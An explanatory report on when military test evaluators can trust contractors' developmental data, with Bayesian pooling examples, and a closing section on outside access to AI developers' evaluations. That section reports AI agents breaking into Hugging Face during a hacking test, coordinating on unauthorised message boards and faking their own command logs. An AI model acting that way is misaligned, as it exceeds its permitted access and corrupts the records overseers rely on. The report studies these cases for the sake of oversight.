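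DOT&E had observed all the completed tests, but wrote that it couldn't yet provide an accurate evaluation because the programme hadn't finished retesting the upgrades. The detector tested in August differed slightly from the one the services would buy. The programme planned to verify the changes with soldiers in the last three months of 2025, before a full-rate production decision planned for March 2026.

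In July 2025, before that retest, DOT&E removed the detector from its oversight list because, it said, development had stabilised and no significant upgrades remained. This may have been a sensible use of a much smaller staff, but it also means that DOT&E might not publish a final evaluation of whether the corrections worked.

### Programmes missing from the record

The detector illustrates a wider problem with learning from published cases, which do not represent all programmes. DOT&E's list is weighted towards programmes that are expensive, important in combat or of interest to Congress and Pentagon leaders, and these tend to be complicated. Minor changes to simple equipment, such as a new bumper on a truck, are unlikely to appear. DOT&E also evaluates only some of the listed systems each year. At the end of fiscal year 2025 the list contained 173 systems, but DOT&E published 28 system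 evaluations that year and judged the suitability of only 13 systems. Ten of the reports lacked enough data for a full assessment.

The cases people retell are an even narrower selection. Ellner chose the turret because the difference was striking, and DOT&E's reports focus on deficiencies because part of their purpose is to get problems fixed. People have little reason to write about a case where a contractor measures a truck's payload correctly and the operational testers accept the figure. Integrated testing may succeed this way hundreds of times for each failure like the turret's.

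The figures are also biased in the other direction because they leave out the worst systems, whose programmes collapse during development and never reach an operational test. Other systems reach one only after years of repairs, so their operational results are weak evidence of how well the original developmental data would have held up.

The turret, F-35 and detector cases therefore show how developmental evidence can mislead or go out of date, but not how often it does. Estimating the frequency would require every developmental result that evaluators accepted for a given set of programmes, including the unremarkable ones, and the matching result from operational testing or service. The National Research Council panel recommended a database that would allow such comparisons for reliability. Payload, range and accuracy would need separate comparisons, because a contractor whose reliability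 figures fall by half in the field may still have measured payload correctly.

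## Combining developmental and operational data in one estimate

In the constructed truck example, the evaluator now has two sets of usable data. The trucks had four mission failures in 2,000 miles of operational testing. Suppose they had five failures in the contractor's 10,000 qualified miles, and that the agency scored both logs by the same criteria. The evaluator can use the operational data alone, pool both sets as if they came from one test, or give the developmental data partial weight.

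All three methods estimate the truck's failure rate, the expected number of mission failures per mile. If the rate is constant, its reciprocal is the average distance between failures, so the truck's 1,000-mile requirement allows at most 0.001 failures per mile.

Operational data alone give 2,000 miles ÷ 4 failures, or 500 miles between failures, so the truck misses its requirement. These data come from the right conditions, but four failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 195 to 1,835 miles. Pooling the operational and developmental data gives 12,000 miles ÷ 9 failures, or 1,333 miles between failures, and the truck passes.

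Evaluators have usually been cautious about combining data from different test phases. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman wrote in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon's reliability used only data from the last test phase, typically because that phase tested the most representative configuration.

### Do the two tests agree?

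Pooling is justified only if the truck fails at the same rate in both tests, a condition statisticians call homogeneity. The operational test accounts for one sixth of the hypothetical truck's 12,000 miles. If the rates were equal, each of the nine failures would have a one-in-six chance of falling in that test, and the expected number there would be 1.5. The binomial probability of four or more is about 0.048. Such a lopsided split is possible but unlikely, so pooling is doubtful. Evaluators also have good reasons to expect more failures when soldiers use the truck than on a test track.

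The result depends on how the failures are scored. If the agency had accepted one of the programme office's two objections, three of the eight failures would have come from the operational test. The probability of three or more failures in that test is about 0.13, which few statisticians would treat as a warning.

Passing such a check is weak evidence that the truck fails at the same rate in both tests. The National Academies' *Examples of Combining Information*, a chapter from the panel that advised the Army on the Stryker, warned that checks on small samples "tend to be somewhat forgiving". Suppose the truck fails twice as often in the field. With nine failures in total, four or more would fall in the operational test only about 24 per cent of the time, so the check would usually miss the difference. The panel added that moderate differences often don't matter in practice, but a doubled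 rate would matter a great deal for this truck. It would average 1,500 miles between failures on the track but only 750 in the field, short of a 1,000-mile requirement.

### Partial weight

An evaluator who thinks the developmental data are relevant, but not as good as operational data, can multiply both their failures and their miles by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The truck's estimated distance between failures is then:

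(2,000 + 10,000w) / (4 + 5w)

A weight of 0 discards the developmental data, and a weight of 1 pools them in full.

The formula follows from Bayesian statistics, in which analysts describe what they know about the failure rate as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the new data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the new data given each possible rate. Analysts multiply the two and rescale the result to get the posterior, the distribution after the data arrive.

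The usual prior for a constant failure rate, λ, is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). An analyst can read a as a number of failures and b as the number of miles in which they occurred. If testers then observe r failures in T miles, the posterior is another gamma distribution with parameters a + r and b + T.

The likelihood of the truck's developmental data is proportional to λ^5 × e^(−10,000λ). Raising it to the power w gives λ^(5w) × e^(−10,000wλ). If the analyst starts with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which adds no failures or miles, the result is a gamma prior equivalent to 5w failures in 10,000w miles. The operational data add four failures and 2,000 miles. The posterior's mean failure rate is therefore (4 + 5w) / (2,000 + 10,000w), and its reciprocal is the weighted estimate.

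Statisticians call this a power prior. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000. According to *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021), they designed it for earlier data on the same response as in the current study. For the truck, both logs must therefore record mission failures.

The posterior also gives the probability that the truck meets its requirement, under the model's assumptions.

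| Weight (constructed example) | Failures counted | Miles counted | Miles between failures | Probability of at least 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2,000 | 500 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3,000 | 667 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4,000 | 800 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 | 12,000 | 1,333 | 85% |

At a weight of 0.4, the estimate reaches the requirement, but the probability that the truck meets it is only slightly above 50 per cent. If the Army wanted to be 80 per cent sure of this, it could accept the truck only at a much higher weight.

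### Choosing the weight before the results

Whether the truck passes depends on the weight given to the contractor's data. The programme office could argue for 0.5, which gives 1,077 miles and a pass, because soldiers drove every mile of the contractor's run on the right mix of roads. The agency could argue for 0.1, which would fail the truck, because the run had no night convoys and factory engineers were nearby. Both positions are defensible, so the agency has to set the weight along with its other criteria for accepting data, before the operational test and preferably before the contractor's run.

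DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, from its now-cancelled guidebook on test master plans, took a similar position. It required each plan to state how the evaluators would include earlier information, which prior they would use and how they had derived it. Evaluators were to weight the earlier data by relevance, and they could not use priors so strong that they "allow virtually no learning" from the operational test.

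Full pooling of the truck's data comes close to that. With a weight of 1, the truck could have seven mission failures in its 2,000 operational miles, or one every 286 miles, and still average exactly 1,000 miles between failures overall. A sensible limit might be to borrow no more developmental miles than the operational test supplies. For the truck, that means a weight of 0.2 and an estimate of 800 miles.

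The weight is also easier to discuss in miles. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes the effective size of the earlier sample as roughly its actual size times the weight, so the working group can ask how many operational miles the contractor's 10,000 are worth. In *Bayesian Reliability*, Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) did this kind of conversion with invented data on a bomb. They counted 17 earlier, partly realistic trials as seven, which narrowed the 95 per cent interval for the bomb's reliability from 60–96 per cent to 67–96 per cent.

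The agency could instead set a rule in advance for calculating the weight from the data. *From priors to performance* (2026) presents this approach, called dynamic borrowing, as an alternative to a fixed weight. The weight has its own prior and falls if the two tests disagree. Dynamic borrowing tends to be cautious. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) studied a common version with normal and pass/fail data and showed that, as both samples grow, the weight concentrates at 0 if the samples conflict but doesn't concentrate at 1 if they agree.

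Dynamic borrowing therefore appeals to a sceptical evaluator, but it won't settle a case like the truck's, because nine failures contain little information about the right weight. The result would depend mostly on the prior chosen for the weight, and the two sides would argue about that prior instead. The 2026 paper on the optimal weight still describes the choice as an open question, although it concludes that fully compatible data should not be discounted.

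### Correcting the data instead of discounting them

Giving optimistic data a low weight reduces their influence but does not remove their bias. If the evaluator knows roughly how much harder field use is on trucks, it is better to correct for the difference.

Suppose the hypothetical truck travels half as far between failures in the field as on the track. Each developmental mile then counts as half an operational mile, and the estimate becomes (2,000 + 5,000) ÷ 9, or 778 miles between failures. If the distance between failures were instead 10 per cent shorter in the field, the estimate would be 1,222 miles, and if it were 30 per cent shorter, 1,000 miles.

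Analysts disagree about the usual size of this reduction. Army evaluators typically planned for 10 per cent, according to a 2014 Army presentation. A 2015 study of a light tactical vehicle described 10 to 30 per cent as common, and a study of the Stryker family gave 20 to 50 per cent for a typical vehicle programme. The truck passes at the low end of these estimates and fails at the high end, so the agency must also choose the size of the reduction in advance.

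To gain anything from the contractor's 10,000 miles, the evaluator needs outside evidence about the reduction, for example from similar vehicles. The truck's own data suggest a reduction of 75 per cent, from 2,000 miles to 500, but applying that correction just returns the operational estimate of 500, so the contractor's miles would add nothing.

### Eight kinds of Stryker

The Stryker family provided such evidence because its variants share a chassis and most of them went through both kinds of test in 2003. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues analysed eight variants in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*. The variants were required to average 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that stop a mission. They had 131 aborts in 192,793 developmental miles and 68 in 66,749 operational miles.

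In the Bayesian model, each of the eight variants has its own reliability, but all eight reliabilities come from a common distribution, so the estimates for variants with little data also use data from the others. A single factor, the same for every variant, describes how the distance between aborts changes from developmental to operational testing. The distances follow a Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a vehicle accumulates mileage. The priors were vague so that the data would determine the results.

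The estimated factor was 0.83, a reduction of 17 per cent. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.53 to 1.26, so an improvement was still possible, but the probability of a reduction under the model was 83 per cent.

The table compares estimates from operational data alone with those from the combined model. The figures are miles between system aborts, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Variant | Operational aborts | Operational data alone | Combined |
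|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 1 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Fire support | 1 | 2,306 (414–91,082) | 2,114 (994–4,247) |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2,687 (743–22,187) | 2,130 (1,038–4,185) |
| Mortar carrier | 4 | 1,130 (441–4,148) | 1,175 (504–2,412) |
| Anti-tank missile | 12 | 861 (493–1,667) | 1,541 (870–2,649) |
| Engineer squad | 13 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |
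| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | No estimate (at least 657) | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

The commander's vehicle shows the benefit most clearly. Its operational estimate of 8,494 miles was based on a single abort, although no individual vehicle had driven much more than 2,000 miles. In the developmental test, the variant had averaged less than 2,200 miles. The combined estimate is much more believable. The intervals also shrank for the other three variants with between one and four aborts. The medical vehicle had no developmental data and no aborts, so its estimate depends heavily on the other seven variants.

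Combining the data made the intervals wider in miles for variants with more operational data. The infantry carrier's interval grew from 614 to 1,096 miles wide, partly because its estimate rose and higher estimates tend to have wider intervals. The comparison is also imperfect because only the operational figures assume a constant failure rate. When Dickinson and colleagues assumed a constant rate throughout, they reported more precise estimates for the variants with few failures.

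Combining the data also raised the estimates for the infantry carrier and the anti-tank vehicle from below the 1,000-mile requirement to above it, although both intervals still include values below the requirement. The infantry carrier had more than half of all the operational aborts, so its estimate least needed support from other data. An evaluator should hesitate to let results from a gentler test and other vehicles outweigh 35 failures in the field.

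Dickinson and colleagues described the combined estimates as more accurate and more precise. Accuracy is harder to establish because nobody knew the vehicles' true reliability, and it depends partly on whether one factor can describe every variant. Simple division suggests that the engineer vehicle's average fell from 717 miles to 290 between the tests, while the mortar carrier's rose from 529 to 1,130. Small samples could explain much of this, especially for the mortar carrier, but the model doesn't allow the change between tests to differ by variant. The version in Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman's article is even more restrictive because its factor can only represent a drop in reliability.

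In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) re-estimated the Stryker's reliability with several Bayesian methods and measured how each assumption affected the results. They found the approach promising but stressed that defensible results need careful, justifiable assumptions.

### Planning a shorter test for the Humvee's replacement

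Analysts can also use earlier data to decide how long the next test must be. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Common Components Across Multiple System Configurations* (Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues, 2015) examines the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, which was to replace the Humvee. Eight prototypes had been through three phases of developmental testing, with repair periods between phases.

The model gives each of 26 failure modes, such as faults in the brakes or the steering, its own rate, and estimates how much the repairs between phases reduced it. A traditional analysis would divide total miles by total failures. Because the prototypes had only 91 mission failures, the analysts also used less serious failures of essential parts, which brought the total to 1,321. A leaking brake line, for example, is useful evidence about brakes that might later lock. But the requirement concerned mission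 failures, so an analyst who uses lesser faults has to assume that they are a good guide to serious ones.

As a trial, the analysts planned a test for one failure mode, the automatic fire extinguishing system, with a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures. With one failure allowed, the classical plan needed 7,780 miles of testing and the Bayesian plan needed 2,940. With five allowed, the classical plan needed 18,550 miles and the Bayesian plan needed 8,580.

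Both plans set the buyer's risk at 10 per cent but define it differently. The classical plan uses the chance that a bad system passes, while the Bayesian plan uses the chance that a system that has passed is bad, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know but depends on the prior. Under the classical plan with one failure allowed, a good system had a 58 per cent chance of failing the test, while the Bayesian plan limited the corresponding risk to the manufacturer to 5 per cent.

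These savings demonstrate a method, but they don't show how much testing the real programme could have skipped, because they cover only one of 26 failure modes and the analysts altered the data behind their published results to protect proprietary information. The slides also describe a correction for field conditions, a factor mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 that represents a reduction in reliability, but the printed formula multiplies the failure rate by that factor, which would make the system far more reliable in the field. This may be only a misprint, but a reviewer would need to see the code before accepting the shorter test.

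### The Army's cautious prior for a missile

The Army's evaluators have tried deliberately conservative priors. *A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* (Griffiths and Thompson, 2014) describes a missile whose new version differed from the old one only in its payload. The old version had succeeded in 116 of 124 operational trials, or 93.5 per cent.

Giving those trials full weight would have meant treating it as certain that the new payload made no difference. The evaluators kept 93.5 per cent as the most likely value but increased the variance tenfold, which gave a 95 per cent range of 74 to 98 per cent. The prior then counts as roughly 16 trials instead of 124, which is a weight of about 0.13 in the terms used for the truck.

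The new missile then succeeded in 37 of 38 developmental trials. The evaluators counted these trials in full because, for this system, developmental and operational tests were essentially the same and nobody had changed the missile between tests. A conventional test to demonstrate the requirement would have needed 20 firings without a failure, but with the earlier evidence the missile could fail once in 20 firings and still pass.

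Griffiths and Thompson's other example is more like the truck. A device for countering roadside bombs had been tested in a laboratory chamber but not in the field, so they assumed a 10 per cent drop in the average time between failures and added some uncertainty for the change in conditions. The resulting prior would again allow one or two failures in an operational test that otherwise permitted none. This prior is weaker because the 10 per cent was a customary planning figure, not a measurement of this device.

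### Errors that no weight can fix

Errors in the data carry over into a combined estimate. Suppose the hypothetical truck's maker left three operator errors out of its log, and the agency would have scored all three as mission failures. The developmental count should then be eight. Correcting it would lower the fully pooled estimate from 1,333 miles to 1,000, but nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission. If the developmental data had a weight of 0.1, the correction would lower the estimate only from 667 miles to 625, so a low weight reduces the error but does not remove it.

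Data from unrepresentative conditions, such as those from the turret tested on a stationary vehicle, have a similar problem. An evaluator can widen the prior to reflect the uncertainty, but can get the missing evidence only from a different test.

Failure modes that nobody has seen are even harder to account for. In an example from the National Academies panel, a vehicle shows ten failure modes in developmental testing. Four of them reappear at a higher rate in the operational test, along with a new one. The light tactical vehicle model fixes the number of modes in advance, and Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues listed allowing for an unknown number as future work. Overconfidence can make the problem worse because, as Wilson and Fronczyk pointed out, a value with zero probability in the prior keeps zero probability whatever the data show. If an engineer's prior rules out any further failure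 of the truck's redesigned fuel filter, no number of filter failures in the operational test will change the result.

### Bayesian methods in acceptance decisions

The main argument for combining data is that operational tests are often too short to settle the question on their own, as the truck's interval of 195 to 1,835 miles shows. The National Academies have repeatedly encouraged the Pentagon to use all relevant information, and DOT&E has funded research on how to do it. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, reported that their team had developed Bayesian methods that use data from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests as well as simulations. Sieck and Kolsti (2023), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, noted that classical methods remain more common in defence testing but argued that Bayesian ones can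 give better estimates.

The opposing argument is partly about who chooses the prior. Griffiths and Thompson wrote that the Army's independent evaluator does not trust "expert opinion" from developers. They quoted the statistician Bradley Efron, who observed that the US drug regulator wants objective proof and doesn't care how well Pfizer expects its new drug to work. Army guidance at the time also required programmes to demonstrate reliability with "statistical confidence", which evaluators interpreted classically.

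A bad prior can seriously distort the estimate. In an example from the National Academies, experts are nearly certain that a system fails less than a quarter of the time, and their prior for its failure rate has a mean of 5 per cent. The system then fails in 10 of 20 trials, but the posterior mean is only 20 per cent because the prior counts as much as 40 trials.

Combining data also takes expertise that a test agency may not have. Dickinson and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was considerably more complex than the usual one, and that no single model suits every system. An understaffed evaluator might have to rely on outside statisticians, possibly the contractor's.

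Supporters can answer part of this by building priors only from test data and keeping them weak, as the Army did for its missile. In conservative Bayesian inference, a stricter method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then make the most pessimistic reliability claim that the evidence allows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies this method to software and presents it as a guard against dangerously optimistic claims.

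The dispute is also less about Bayesian statistics than it appears. Dickinson and colleagues fitted a classical regression to the same Stryker data, also assuming a common shift between tests, and got broadly similar results. Both methods depend on the judgement that developmental data from one vehicle are informative about another in the field. Using only operational data is also a judgement, because it gives all earlier data zero weight. That choice is easier to defend when the earlier data come from a company that wants the system to pass.

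For the hypothetical truck, the agency could report its operational finding of 500 miles as the main result, alongside the combined estimate at the weight agreed beforehand. It should also report that the verdict changes at a weight of 0.4, where the contractor's 10,000 miles count as 4,000, twice the distance soldiers drove in the operational test. Officials who find it unreasonable to give the contractor's data that much weight can reject the claim that the truck has met its requirement without settling on an exact weight.

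## Access to AI developers' evaluations: plans, presence and raw results

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run most of the tests of their own models. They report the results in a system card, a document they publish when they release the model. A government office considering buying the model, or an outside researcher assessing whether it is dangerous, must then decide which results to rely on. Operational evaluators face much the same decision with a truck maker's endurance run. In both cases the company knows the system best, holds nearly all the data and gains from a good result.

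People who propose outside checks on AI companies have mostly borrowed from other fields. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models, drew on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries for its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, used lessons from safety testing in transport and aviation. Comparing a system card with a weapons contractor's data is mostly new, and Anthropic, Apollo Research and Haven might not endorse the comparison.

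### Agreeing the plan

DOT&E approves the plan for a major weapon's operational test before the test begins. AI developers choose the tests for their system cards themselves, and outsiders usually negotiate only over the scope of their own work.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how such a negotiation can go. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was giving them a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access.

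On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned, whether they had hidden their actions and whether they had worked together. Six of the seven closely match a list of questions for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the other question, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

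Readers can see what the agreement left out by comparing it with METR's earlier list. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

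OpenAI kept a similar degree of control in November 2026, when it announced longer assessments by four outside groups. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. METR will look for behaviour that OpenAI didn't intend in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI selected the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

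Apollo's assessment is closer to a weapons test plan because it starts from four specific claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. An evaluator following the Pentagon's practice would also write down, before seeing any data, what would refute each claim. Otherwise the two sides could agree that a model had disabled a monitoring tool and still argue about whether that was subversion or a clumsy attempt to repair the tool.

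Outsiders have even less influence when they review a report that the developer has already written. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the report's public version contained much of the evidence, including capability tests, an alignment audit and observations of models in use. A reviewer can catch a bad inference from such evidence but can't examine results from tests that nobody ran.

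In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI proposes that evaluators disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness (the software around the model), the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A Pentagon test master plan must give similar details about each test event before it takes place, while a developer could meet OpenAI's standard by describing the test afterwards.

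### Being there

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models before release through an external interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI. Governments have similar access. Under 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive the companies' major new models before and after public release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Both companies and Google DeepMind had made a similar pledge to the British institute in 2023. By June 2024, Haven wrote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any model before launch.

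The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, has since had deeper access. OpenAI reported that the institute tested its models for hacking ability without the filters that normally block hacking requests. This gives a better measure of what the models can do than testing the public versions would.

These evaluators are better off than the Army's in one respect, because a developer can give several institutes the same model at once, and each can run its own test without needing to watch the developer's. But tests of a finished model don't reveal how the company trained it, how it behaves inside the company, or how often the company repeated an evaluation before reporting a result. Suppose a developer tests a model for deception five times, changes the instructions each time and publishes only the last score. An outsider could reproduce that score without learning about the other four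 tests.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company, might get access to its evaluations. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Both companies described access similar to an employee's.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. METR is so far the only evaluator at this level. UA.News reported that evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier get less information but can publish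 without permission, while those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's consent to publish.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, followed on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo, it named Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo described its own arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

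| Arrangement | People and time | Material | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | Records of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No prior approval; redactions in limited categories |
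| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, due to start in December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |

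Goodfire's work looks less like independent evaluation, since OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience.

Critics focused on whom the evaluators may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

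The restriction matters because much of what an observer learns isn't in any official record. In the constructed truck example, the evaluator could learn about the leaking hose only from someone who had seen the mechanics tighten it. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be an engineer's message that a test "looked broken, so we reran it".

Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals could make employees hesitate to answer evaluators'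 questions.

OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Pentagon observers need a security clearance, which serves some of the same purposes. But under the 2010 memorandum on test data, DOT&E picked its own observers, and a contractor had no say in who got a clearance.

The evaluator's other business can be a problem too. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it will fund directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Under Anthropic's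 own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the Hugging Face investigation.

### Getting the raw results

That investigation also helps show how much raw data an outsider can get. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which are full records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but they are poor evidence of how many agents took part, because the search was more likely to find agents that did.

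After Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had the board itself, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

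They then checked whether the transcripts were complete, much as a data authentication group would. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the records captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

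Unlike a truck, some agents could also tamper with their own test records. They had found out how to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of them seemed to be small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out more successful tampering.

The investigators also could not question the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could not retrieve data from the company's systems and had to request each dataset. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

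The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the models under investigation. The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The investigators spot-checked the work by hand but acknowledged that they often had to defer to it. A Pentagon test agency would have to accredit such a tool before using it, and would surely ask whether a model could be trusted to report on copies of itself.

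The private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it can't support any claim about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

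When METR reviews a company's own risk report, it may see fewer raw results and more documents about them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic provided non-public evidence that included five passages missing from the published report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator can use such material to find weak arguments but can't recalculate a score from it.

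OpenAI's new arrangements give evaluators access to more raw material but limit what they can do with it. Transluce will be able to read models' unedited reasoning and a large number of transcripts from training and testing. It can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether it received it. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

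These disclosures help readers judge how far to trust a report, although an evaluator may not always object to a company's redactions. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement, for example by making it selective about which redactions to contest.

### What laws and agreements require

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest right of access. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that doesn't provide it.

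Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. At the federal level, the companies have made only voluntary pledges. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge of employee-like access, and thezvi took OpenAI's use of it as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

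None of the three gives an outsider the power to approve a developer's test plan. The Commission can run its own tests, and an auditor can criticise the developer's tests afterwards, but neither can block a test until its plan is adequate, as DOT&E can with operational tests. This matters most for tests that can't be repeated. If a developer fails to save intermediate versions of a model during training, for instance, no later evaluation can establish when a dangerous behaviour first appeared.

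### What the Pentagon can ask of a vendor

A government buyer can use a contract to get access that the law doesn't provide. The contract terms in the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on test master plans already cover evaluation data for AI algorithms. They include early access to test plans and the right to observe tests. As written, these terms give more access than OpenAI has offered Transluce.

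However, the manual was written for acquisition programmes, which differ from a contract for a commercial chatbot. By the time the Pentagon orders a general-purpose model, the developer has usually trained it and finished most of the tests in its system card. The buyer, like the evaluator who discovers that the truck has already covered 5,000 miles, has missed those tests. It can ask for the transcripts, but it can observe only future tests, such as those of the next version.

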